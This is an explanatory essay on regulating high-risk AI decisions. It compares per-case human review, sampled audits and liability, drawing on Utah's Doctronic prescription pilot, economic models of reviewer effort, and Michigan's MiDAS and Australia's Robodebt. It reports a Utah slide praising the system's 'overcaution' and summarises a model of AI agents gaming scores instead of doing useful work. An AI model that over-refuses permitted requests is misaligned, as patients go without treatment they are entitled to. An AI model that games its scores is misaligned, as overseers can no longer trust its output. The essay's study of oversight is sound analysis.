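# Should regulators require human review or statistical checks of high-risk AI decisions?

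## The regulatory choice and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or prepare decisions that trained professionals used to make alone, such as whether an X-ray needs a second look or whether a patient may go on taking a drug. The systems make mistakes, some of which injure people. A regulator that allows such a system into use must decide how its mistakes will be found and who will pay for the harm from those that are missed. It can require a person to check every decision, require measured error rates that experts confirm by examining a sample of decisions, or let whoever must pay for the harm choose the method of checking.

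### One prescription renewal

In Utah, a state pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. For example, a patient whose prescription for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, has run out first creates an account and proves her identity. She photographs the pill bottle, and the software reads the drug, the dose and her name from the label. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the system asks her why she takes the drug and whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory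 tests. It uses her answers and a set of clinical guidelines to approve the renewal, deny it or refer her to a physician. An approved renewal goes to her pharmacy and covers another 30, 60 or 90 days.

Suppose her kidneys have weakened since her last appointment without her knowing, and the old dose no longer suits her. She can answer every question honestly and still have that dose renewed. The dispensing record will probably not help, because the same office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists recent laboratory values, new diagnoses and hospital discharge summaries among the information that such records do not reliably contain.

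A regulator could require a physician to read the interview and the system's recommendation, and to approve the recommendation before anything goes to the pharmacy. If she asks for a kidney test, the error never reaches the patient. But she must spend time on every case, including the great majority in which the system was right, and every patient must wait for her approval.

The physician could also read the case after the renewal has gone out. The patient then doesn't have to wait, but correcting a mistake means calling the pharmacy or the patient, who may already have taken the pills for several days. Both arrangements are *human review*, in which a person examines an individual AI decision and can change it before or soon after it takes effect. The renewal in the second arrangement is still an *autonomous output*, an AI decision that takes effect without a person approving it.

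In a *sampled audit*, experts examine a random share of the decisions already made to estimate how often the system errs. The last phase of the Doctronic agreement provides for a monthly review of 5 to 10 percent of renewals, so there is at least a 90 percent chance that nobody would look at this patient's case. An audit may still help her if it exposes a weakness in the system before her next renewal.

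Finally, staff can monitor the system without approving or even reading individual cases. They watch the approval rate, complaints from pharmacists and automatic alerts, and they can pause the system or take a drug off its list. In this wider arrangement, called *human oversight*, people monitor an AI system and can intervene without necessarily seeing every decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

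Writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but do not always mean the same things by these phrases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process runs by default and she can stop or redirect it. If a physician does nothing and a prescription renewal stays in the queue, she was in the loop; if it goes to the pharmacy anyway, she was at most on it. A screen that gives her ten minutes to veto a renewal therefore puts her on the loop, though it may look much like a screen that asks for her approval, which puts her in it.

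What a person on the loop can change also depends on when they intervene. Someone who watches in real time can still stop a particular renewal, while someone who reads the logs once a week can change only how the system handles later ones.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use a broader definition, under which anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision is in the loop. This includes some people whom Baum and Laux would describe as on the loop. Crootof and colleagues do not require the person to be effective, because they want to describe current law, which often puts people into such processes without making sure that they can do the job.

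So a regulator cannot tell from either phrase how much checking goes on. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that doctors were in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". A physician who approves every renewal without reading it still counts as a gate in the causal sense, but Baum and Laux would not call her an overseer, because they reserve that term for someone with the preparation and the position to step in and substantially reduce the risk.

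Three further terms describe how well review works. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer detects and corrects. A *false override* occurs when a reviewer changes a correct AI decision to a wrong one. If the system gets 100 of 10,000 renewal requests wrong and reviewers correct 60 of those errors, the catch rate is 60 percent. If the reviewers also make 30 false overrides, 70 errors remain, a net reduction of 30. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate.

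### One decision or the whole system

A physician who reviews the lisinopril renewal has to judge whether this patient should get this drug now. A regulator deciding whether to let the system run has to judge how often it will err across all the patients it will serve, and how badly. Sound review of individual cases does not settle the regulator's question, because reviewers who see cases one at a time may each find nothing odd in a renewal while the system misjudges one class of drugs slightly but consistently. A sampled audit can reveal that pattern, but too late for patients who have already taken the pills.

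A *statistical check* requires a company to show that its system's error rate is within a set limit, by testing the system before use and sampling its decisions afterwards. Because a sample only estimates the true error rate, the result needs a *confidence bound*, the highest error rate compatible with the observed errors at a stated confidence level. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For a system handling 10,000 renewals a month, that would mean up to about 100 wrong decisions a month.

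Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers focus too much on individual decisions. Before a case reaches the human reviewer, other people have chosen the training data and framed the question that the system answers, and still others will later act on the result or evaluate it. They propose regulating the people and the machine as one system, which includes asking what the reviewer is there to do. The reviewer may be there to correct errors, to ensure that somebody is accountable, or to provide the human decision-maker that treating a person with dignity seems to require. A low catch rate matters less if the purpose is accountability or dignity.

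Responsibility for the system may also fall on more than one organisation. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes the *provider*, which builds an AI system and places it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it to make decisions. The distinction is also useful outside the EU. Doctronic is both provider and deployer. When a hospital buys a system from a software company, the company is the provider and can test the software across many hospitals, but only the hospital, as deployer, knows how many cases it expects each physician to review in an hour.

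### Two kinds of error

A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways. If approval counts as the positive result, a *false positive* is a renewal that the system grants but should have refused, and a *false negative* is one that it refuses but should have granted. The labels depend on what the system is meant to detect. In cancer screening, the positive result is a suspected tumour, so a false negative is a missed cancer, which is usually the more serious mistake.

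The two errors seldom do equal harm. Wrongly renewing a prescription can keep a patient on a drug that now harms her, while wrongly refusing can leave her without one she needs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy insists on counting the harm from refusals too, citing an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The estimate covers every reason for missing doses, so it doesn't measure the harm from wrongful refusals by an AI system, but it does show that refusing is not automatically the safe choice.

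The burden of a refusal depends on how the process is designed. If the patient has to find a doctor herself, her treatment may be interrupted for weeks, whereas a referral to a physician who answers the same day takes a few hours of her time and some minutes of the physician's. With a good referral route, a system's caution does fairly little harm. This may be why *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah's AI office presented to the state's medical board, describes the Doctronic system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". Where no physician is available, the same caution could do real harm.

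A single accuracy figure does not show which kinds of error a system makes. Two systems may each make 100 errors in 10,000 requests, one by wrongly refusing 95 patients and wrongly approving five, the other by doing the reverse. The Utah office's agreement therefore requires the company to report separately how often physicians agree with the system's approvals and how often they agree with its denials.

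### What makes a use high-risk

"High-risk" is a legal category in some places and a loose description in others. The label reflects four properties of the errors a system can make.

The first consideration is how much harm a failure could cause. A late refill of vitamin D is a nuisance, while another month of a blood thinner may kill a patient with internal bleeding. Both were on Doctronic's original drug list, so the risk of a single product can vary greatly from one request to the next. Regulators and engineers therefore group failures into *severity classes* by the harm they can cause, and use these classes to set how rare each failure must be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applied similar reasoning when it proposed adding questions about bleeding before every refill of certain blood thinners and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list entirely.

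An error's reversibility is separate from its severity, since some serious errors leave time for repair. A bank can reopen a wrongly refused loan application, though the house may have gone to another buyer by then, but nobody can undo a stroke. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office is less willing to test a use the greater the harm from a wrong answer and the harder it is to undo. Reversibility also affects the timing of a check, because review after release is much less useful when the damage is immediate and permanent.

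A low error rate can cause a lot of harm when many people are affected, as John Whyte of the American Medical Association has pointed out (Fortune, 2026). At one error per thousand prescriptions, a physician who renews 2,000 a year makes two mistakes, while a system that renews two million makes 2,000. The system's mistakes are also more likely to share a cause, because every copy of the software treats the same pattern the same way until someone finds the fault.

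The last property is whether the affected person can spot the error. A patient who is refused a renewal knows it at once and can complain, but one whose renewal is wrongly approved has no obvious sign of a mistake. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the regulation of physicians, warned that people who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". A company that relies on complaints will therefore tend to hear about its wrongful refusals and miss its wrongful approvals, which are probably the worse errors in this case.

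### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of required human review argue that some decisions need a qualified person's judgement about the individual, which no average can replace. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, for example, argues that each prescription refill needs a fresh clinical assessment.

Supporters of statistical checks would let a system act alone once testing shows that its errors are rare enough for their severity class, and would then audit samples of its decisions to check that errors stay rare. They would rather have experts examine a few hundred cases thoroughly than glance at every one.

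The third position is to rely on liability and insurance rather than require either method. If a company must pay for the injuries its system causes, and must carry insurance so that it can pay, it has a reason to choose the checks that prevent the most harm for their cost. Its insurer also has a reason to examine the system closely, because it must price the risk.

*Staged release* combines the first two. It starts with full human review, which is reduced step by step as the system meets set performance targets. Utah has adopted it for prescription renewals, moving from approval of each renewal to review soon after issue and then to random sampling, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The early reviews protect patients and supply the data the regulator uses to decide whether to relax review. If physicians approve renewals without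 much thought, their high rate of agreement with the system will allow it to advance, even though that agreement is not evidence that it performs well.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether reviewers catch errors. If they catch most of the severe ones, moving to sampling would allow injuries that reviewers could have prevented, but if they catch few, requiring review delays decisions and adds a sign-off while preventing few injuries.

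A second disagreement is about measurement. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which objects to renewals without a physician's review at the time, says that agreement rates between physicians and the system do not by themselves establish that it is safe for the system to act independently. Agreement is limited evidence of safety because both can make the same mistake. If a record omits signs of kidney failure, a physician who relies on it will miss the condition, as the software does. Even with a perfect measure of error, estimating the risk of a disaster that happens once in a million cases would require a great many cases.

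Liability does not require companies to prove safety in advance, but it depends on injured people noticing the injury, tracing it to the decision and finding a defendant who can pay. The less likely any of these steps is, the less a company loses by checking too little.

The positions also differ in what a regulator can enforce. An inspector can easily confirm that a physician approved a renewal, but will struggle to confirm that she thought about it. A regulator can recalculate an error rate if it can draw the sample itself and choose who judges the cases. Aviation and medicine have both had to divide authority between people and machines under these constraints, and each side cites them as precedent.

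## When checking an AI decision is worth its cost

Every review of an AI decision costs money, but it prevents harm only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer notices. Whether a review is worth its cost therefore depends on how often the AI errs, how much harm its errors cause and how good the reviewer is at catching them. A short calculation can combine these quantities, though some of them change as AI improves.

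### The break-even rule

Let p be the AI's error rate and L the loss from an uncaught error. Without review, the expected loss per case is p·L. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces this to p·(1 − d)·L, so review prevents an expected loss of p·d·L per case.

Against this stand two costs. Each review costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. The other cost comes from false overrides. If she makes them in a fraction f of the correct decisions, at a cost of K each, that adds (1 − p)·f·K per case. Review pays when

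p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct decisions. Each review costs $20, and each wrong override costs $1,000. The table applies the rule to three hypothetical AI systems.

| Error rate | Loss per uncaught error | Harm prevented per case | Cost of review | Cost of false overrides | Net result per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
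| 2% | $5,000 | $60.00 | $20.00 | $9.80 | +$30.20 |
| 0.2% | $5,000 | $6.00 | $20.00 | $9.98 | −$23.98 |
| 0.2% | $500,000 | $600.00 | $20.00 | $9.98 | +$570.02 |

Human review gains about $30 a case when the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, but loses about $24 a case when the AI errs in 0.2 percent. At that lower rate, review would lose about $4 a case even if the reviewer were unpaid, because she would wrongly override about eight correct decisions for every error she caught. If each error costs $5,000, review breaks even at an error rate of about 1 percent.

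Even at an error rate of 0.2 percent, review saves money if an uncaught error costs more than about $25,000. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether review is worth its cost.

The rule uses averages, which can mislead. Suppose one error in 50 costs $200,000 and the others cost $1,000 each, so the average is still about $5,000. At a 2 percent error rate, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of all errors but none of the severe ones prevents only $12 of harm per case, which is less than the cost of her work. The rule also leaves out the other purposes of review, such as accountability and dignity, and the value of what reviewers learn about the system.

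### Who bears the loss

The break-even rule includes everyone's losses, but a firm deciding whether to review counts only its own. Suppose the firm whose system errs in 2 percent of cases bears a fifth of each $5,000 loss, and patients and their insurers bear the rest. Review then saves the firm $12 a case but costs it $29.80, so the firm loses about $18 a case even though society gains about $30. In this example, the firm would choose to review only if it bore at least about half of each loss.

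This is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. Liability is one remedy. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that a firm or worker checks as much as is best for society when the expected penalty for a defect equals the damage it does to others. If audits expose only one defect in ten, the penalty for each exposed defect must be ten times the damage.

More checking isn't necessarily better. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to tasks that only earn them a good score. Owners can pay for verification to discourage this. But when all firms verify more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly restores the incentive to divert. So extra verification may not raise welfare if the amount of AI stays the same, though a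 small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. This mechanism requires agents that weigh profit against a score of their own, so it has little bearing on a system that renews a prescription because it lacks a kidney test result.

### Why the catch rate falls with the error rate

The table uses a fixed catch rate of 60 percent, but a reviewer chooses how hard to look and has less reason to look hard when errors are rare. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model a reviewer whose pay depends on the accuracy of what she submits. Extra effort can raise her pay only in the fraction p of cases where the AI is wrong. In a simple version, her chance of finding an error is proportional to her effort, and the burden of that effort is proportional to its square. The level of effort that leaves her best off is then proportional to p.

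If a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors when the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, she will catch only 6 percent when it errs in 0.2 percent. If each error causes a $5,000 loss, this tenfold drop in the error rate cuts the harm she prevents a hundredfold, from $60 a case to 60 cents.

The employer could pay more for accuracy, but Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes, including those that use random spot checks or compare reviewers with one another, may slow this growth. But as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required amount still grows without limit as errors disappear.

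This result extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this problem may delay adopting better AI, let the AI run unchecked, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an organisation that wants effort from its people may invest less in making its AI reliable.

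Experimental evidence suggests that the drop in effort can be modest. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), paid participants judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but their own judgement became only slightly less precise. A bigger problem was that they trusted themselves too much and gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which appears as false overrides in the break-even rule. Effort may fall further in routine work, such as a physician's thousandth renewal, because an online experiment doesn't reproduce those conditions well.

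### The inspection game

The error rate also depends on how much a provider chooses to spend on testing and maintaining its system, and it has less reason to spend if nobody will notice the difference. Game theorists model such situations as *inspection games*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines these as games in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that another party keeps to its legal obligations, which that party has an incentive to violate.

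Suppose maintenance costs the provider $2 a case and keeps the error rate at 0.2 percent, and without maintenance the rate rises to 2 percent. Reading a case properly takes the reviewer $6 worth of effort and catches 60 percent of errors. Each error she catches is worth $1,000 to her in pay or reputation and costs the provider a $500 penalty.

No pair of fixed choices by the reviewer and the provider is stable, because one of them would always do better by switching. If the provider neglects the system, reading earns the reviewer an average of $12 a case, so she reads. If she always reads, neglect costs the provider an extra $5.40 a case in penalties, so it maintains the system. Reading then earns her only $1.20 a case, so she signs without reading. If she always does that, the provider saves $2 a case by neglecting the system.

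In equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomize. The reviewer reads about 37 percent of cases, so maintaining the system costs the provider as much as neglecting it. The provider neglects the system often enough to keep the average error rate at 1 percent, where reading is only just worth the reviewer's effort. She signs every case but catches only about 22 percent of the errors.

If the provider's penalty doubles to $1,000, the reviewer can read half as often and still keep the provider indifferent, so the error rate stays at 1 percent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to auditing AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties". Doubling the reviewer's reward for a catch would instead halve the error rate. In laboratory experiments cited in the paper, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory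 predicts. Penalties on providers are therefore probably more useful than the equilibrium implies.

An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate in advance does better than one who cannot. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games*, this commitment leads the inspected party to act legally for as long as inspections remain. In the example above, a binding promise to read 40 percent of cases would make maintenance always cheaper for the provider than skipping it. A regulation could make such a promise binding, provided that someone can check whether reviewers actually read the cases before signing off on them.

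Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant cases in which it has deliberately made the AI's output wrong, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her incentive then depends on how many cases the employer plants, so it no longer disappears as the AI improves. Planting one case in 50 would add about 40 cents, plus the bonuses, to the cost of each $20 review. It would also let the employer estimate what share of errors reviewers catch. The method fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases. In a clinic, someone would also have to make sure that no planted prescription reached a pharmacy.

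### Doing the work, checking it or signing it

Many workers can also ignore the AI and do the task themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can work by hand, delegate the task to an AI and accept the result, or delegate it and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. With checking effort s, her net gain from checking is

p·(V·a − m)·φ(s) − v(s)

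Here V is how much more success is worth to her than failure, a is her chance of success when she redoes the task, and m is the effort of redoing it. φ(s) is the probability that she detects an error, and v(s) is the burden of checking. The whole benefit is multiplied by p, the AI's error rate, so below some error rate even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile for her. With Huang and colleagues' illustrative numbers and a task that takes 2 units of effort, a worker who could detect two-thirds of errors at full effort stops checking once the AI errs in fewer than about 6 percent of tasks, even though she is neither biased nor mistaken about the AI.

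Small differences between workers can produce large differences in behaviour. In the same illustration, the worker succeeds at 75 percent of tasks and the AI at 65 percent, and she values a success 14 units more than a failure. Delegating a task without checking lowers her expected benefit by 1.4 units, before counting the effort she saves. If she is poor at checking, she does every task by hand when each takes 1.3 units of effort, but delegates them all when each takes 1.5, and her success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent.

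The institution she works for has more at stake. It gains 26 units more from success than from failure, and it bears only 30 percent of the cost of her effort. If a task takes her 2 units of effort, she is 0.6 units better off delegating it without checking. The institution is 2 units worse off, because it loses 2.6 units in expected success and saves only 0.6 units of effort cost.

A better AI can lower the success rate of some workers who are poor at checking its output. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 percent, these workers start delegating tasks that take as little as 0.7 units of effort. Some who used to succeed 75 percent of the time by hand now succeed 70 percent. Workers who are good at checking gain from the same AI because they save effort and still correct many of its errors.

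The abrupt shifts depend on assuming that each additional task a worker delegates brings her the same gain. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share delegated, workers delegate some tasks and keep others, and the shift becomes gradual, though workers still delegate too much. A reviewer whose job is to check AI outputs can't choose to work without the AI, so in this model her effort declines smoothly to zero as errors become rarer. The abrupt shift is therefore more relevant to radiologists whose hospital lets them decide when to use AI than to the physicians who approve Doctronic's renewals.

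Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI, and took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone matched the experts in 14 cases. The fitted catch rate is about 9 percent. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI is far too small to confirm the theory, and Huang and colleagues offer the exercise only to show how to estimate the model.

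### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one workplace to the whole economy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and data accumulate. The cost to verify is

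w·t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the outcome reveals whether the work was right, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, a bad investment only after years. The waiting time counts as a cost even when the expert is doing something else, because somebody remains responsible for the result until the truth emerges. An experienced expert can often judge the outcome sooner, though she also charges more.

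A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. It can afford to verify the result when doing so costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. The *verifiable share* is the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate but does not make experts faster at checking them, so a growing number of these tasks are too expensive to verify. Prescription renewals could be among them, since harm to a patient's kidneys may take months to appear.

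Firms deploy AI on such tasks anyway, and some of the output looks right but is not what anyone wanted. Catalini and colleagues measure this externality by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody reliably verifies and by how far that share departs from human intent. For example, if 40 percent of AI work goes unverified and 5 percent of that is faulty, hidden faults affect 2 percent of all AI work. A deployer verifies too little if it bears only part of the resulting harm, and not at all if it bears none.

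Automation may also reduce the number of people who can check AI decisions. In this model, people gain experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it at a constant rate. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, the stock of experience eventually halves, and the cost of verification doubles if wages stay the same. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* cites a fall of around 16 percent in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with a loss of training, but it does not show that anyone's judgement has become worse.

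*The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a more extreme model of the same problem. In this model, professionals must handle some share of cases without relying on the AI if they are to keep their skills, and that share rises as the AI becomes more reliable. For radiologists it is above nine in ten. The share is this high because the basic model assumes that professionals learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learn from checking correct outputs, the required share is lower, but it still rises with reliability unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure. Required review could therefore help preserve expertise, a benefit the break-even rule omits, but only if reviewers form their own view of the case.

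### Does verification stay limited by human time?

The bleakest conclusions of Catalini and colleagues depend on verification continuing to require scarce human hours. This is partly true by definition, because their model counts only checks that still need people as verification. Once a check becomes automatic, such as a test that a program must pass, the model counts it as execution. How much checking will still need people is an empirical question. They accept that some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find.

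*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) partly supports the assumption, pointing out that a company does not gain reviewers when its AI agents write more code. But the number of decisions people can review in an hour is not fixed. The same work describes studies in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

Reviewers can also skip cases if they know which ones are safe to skip. In tests reported in *The Checking Problem* (2026), when a tool gave no sign of its confidence, people had no basis for reviewing less than all of its output. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share for review fell to 49 percent, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44 percent, but errors exceeded the tolerance.

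People can also review only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) predicted the scores of papers submitted to a scientific conference. Human judgements on three of ten aspects, combined with AI assessments, predicted the scores about as well as human judgements on all ten. However, a language model had extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so the study did not test reviewers working this way.

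The strongest evidence against the assumption comes from the fact-checking experiment, which used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people. They then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

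On that task, human time barely limits accuracy anymore. But the researchers could show this only because a database already held the right answers. For a prescription renewal, someone has to work out the right answer, perhaps months later. AI systems might take over some of this work too. Catalini and colleagues warn that such checkers would share the blind spots of the systems they check, but they assume the size of this effect rather than measure it. Expert hours are still scarce where the truth is slow or expensive to establish, so there is good reason to use them on the cases where they prevent the most harm.

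### What this implies for a mandate

Firms check AI decisions too little when others bear part of the loss from errors, and a review mandate can correct this. The firm that bears a fifth of the loss would skip reviews worth $30 a case to society. A legal requirement makes it do those reviews, and no one has to trace each injury back to a decision.

Requiring the same review for every decision can cost more than it saves. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month, each with a possible loss of $5,000. It errs in 2 percent of the 1,000 difficult cases and in 0.2 percent of the 9,000 easy ones. Based on the figures in the table, reviewing only the difficult cases gains about $30,000 a month, while reviewing all 10,000 loses about $186,000.

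This comparison assumes that reviewers catch 60 percent of errors in both groups. If they can't tell difficult cases from easy ones, they face an average error rate of 0.38 percent and have little reason to look closely at any case. If their effort falls in proportion to the error rate, as in the simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, the catch rate drops to about 11 percent, and even the difficult cases are no longer worth the cost of review. Requiring review of every case can therefore make reviewers less effective in the difficult cases, where review would otherwise be worth requiring.

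A regulator can avoid much of this by requiring review only where p·d·L is large. It can often judge L in advance from the kind of decision, and where L is very large, review may be justified even if errors are rare. It has to test the system to find p. The catch rate is harder to secure, because a law can require a person to review decisions without giving her a reason to check them carefully. Knowledge at Wharton warns that requiring a human in the loop without rethinking pay and accountability can create "the illusion of control without the reality". For the system that errs in 2 percent of cases, review is no longer worth its cost once the catch rate falls below about 30 percent, so a regulator that requires review without measuring the catch rate cannot know whether the requirement does more good than harm.

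## The case for requiring human review

The break-even calculation counts only one benefit of human review, the errors a reviewer catches. Many people who want the law to require review think the reviewer also helps the person whose case is being decided, who may need someone to listen, explain the decision and take responsibility if it turns out to be wrong.

Some legislators came to support required human review after a scandal. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the US congressman Sander Levin called it "completely reckless" for Michigan to let a fully automated system accuse unemployed people of fraud. In 2017 the state's legislature passed a law requiring human involvement in such findings. In Australia, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the minister Bill Shorten defended automated assessments for disability support by saying that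 they kept a human in the loop and that staff could modify the resulting plans.

Some professional bodies and scholars support some form of human review. The American Medical Association promotes "augmented intelligence", software that assists doctors rather than replacing them, and Utah's medical board objects to prescription renewals without a fresh clinical assessment. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues for keeping human experts and using machines to support them. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, calls for human oversight of the algorithms that governments use to detect welfare fraud, along with testing before use and mandatory data reporting.

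Supporters of human review make four arguments. People know facts that the model lacks. They can also recognise unusual cases of a kind nobody tested the model on. Someone who stands to lose money, liberty or medical treatment deserves reasons and a person to appeal to. Finally, an identifiable person should be accountable for the decision.

### Missing facts and unusual cases

Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. The estimate is sound for most patients but badly wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A physician who knows the patient can adjust it. A statistical check would do little for this patient, because the system may still be very accurate on average.

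The argument holds only if the reviewer has the missing fact or finds it. If she works from the same record the software used and asks no one for more information, she has just her general knowledge to add.

A reviewer's general knowledge has some value in unusual cases. Testers can measure a system only on the kinds of cases they have collected, which may not include a rare combination of conditions. The main evidence in the World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* is a study of more than 32,000 medical scans. Radiologists overrode an AI tool on about 2 percent of the scans, or roughly 640, and were right nearly nine times in ten, which is about one useful correction for every 56 scans. These figures don't include the number of scans that both the radiologists and the tool got wrong, so they can't show what share of the tool's errors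 the radiologists caught. They also don't show that the corrected scans were of a kind missing from the tool's test data.

Reviewers can also make too many exceptions. Everyone's circumstances differ in some way, and if reviewers adjust the output whenever they notice a difference, similar people stop getting similar treatment and an accurate system may become less accurate.

### Michigan's MiDAS

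From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) find people guilty of fraud and penalise them. When it adopted the system, the agency laid off about a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

MiDAS compared what people reported when they claimed benefits with what employers reported paying them. When it had only a quarterly total, it spread the wages evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no wages for the other seven. MiDAS would count $500 in wages for every week, so he would appear to have hidden $500 a week while on benefits.

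The system then posted a questionnaire to his online account and gave him ten days to reply. Because it searched records going back six years, many of the people it suspected had stopped checking their accounts. If he didn't answer, the system found him guilty by default. He could also incriminate himself by ticking the wrong box, according to the complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* (E.D. Mich.). The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from his wages and tax refunds.

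A state review of 22,427 of these automated findings concluded that more than 93 percent did not involve fraud. (Accounts differ on whether the agency or the state's Auditor General carried it out.) A larger review then covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In all, the state reversed about 44,000 findings and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

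The gap between 85 and 44 percent is the best evidence for human review. The reviewed findings include only people who received a penalty, so if both groups began with the same share of false accusations, investigators would have had to clear about six in seven of the wrongly accused to produce that gap. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. It may have sent them the cases with better evidence, in which case the investigators deserve less credit.

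Investigators still made mistakes. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent, the agency had based its finding on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 percent, the agency cleared the claimant after contacting them and learning something new. In 7.5 percent, it had received relevant information after its decision but had not reviewed it.

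Reviewing individual cases would have prevented part of the harm. A phone call would have cleared some people and might have cleared many more of those judged by the computer alone, because fraud requires intent, which a wage record cannot show. The agency said that most of the people it cleared in the full review had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. But where the averaging rule produced the accusation, an investigator who applied the same rule only repeated the computer's mistake. To avoid it, the investigator would have had to ask the employer for week-by-week wages and drop the case if the employer did not provide them.

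### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services made much the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. To find people who had been overpaid welfare, it divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If she claimed benefits only in the second half, she would appear to have concealed that amount every fortnight. The department would tell her that she owed money and leave her to prove otherwise. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains that this was unlawful because the law required actual fortnightly income, the government bore the burden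 of proof, and an average was not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

The robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Carney puts the total, including the costs of that settlement, at A$2.4 billion.

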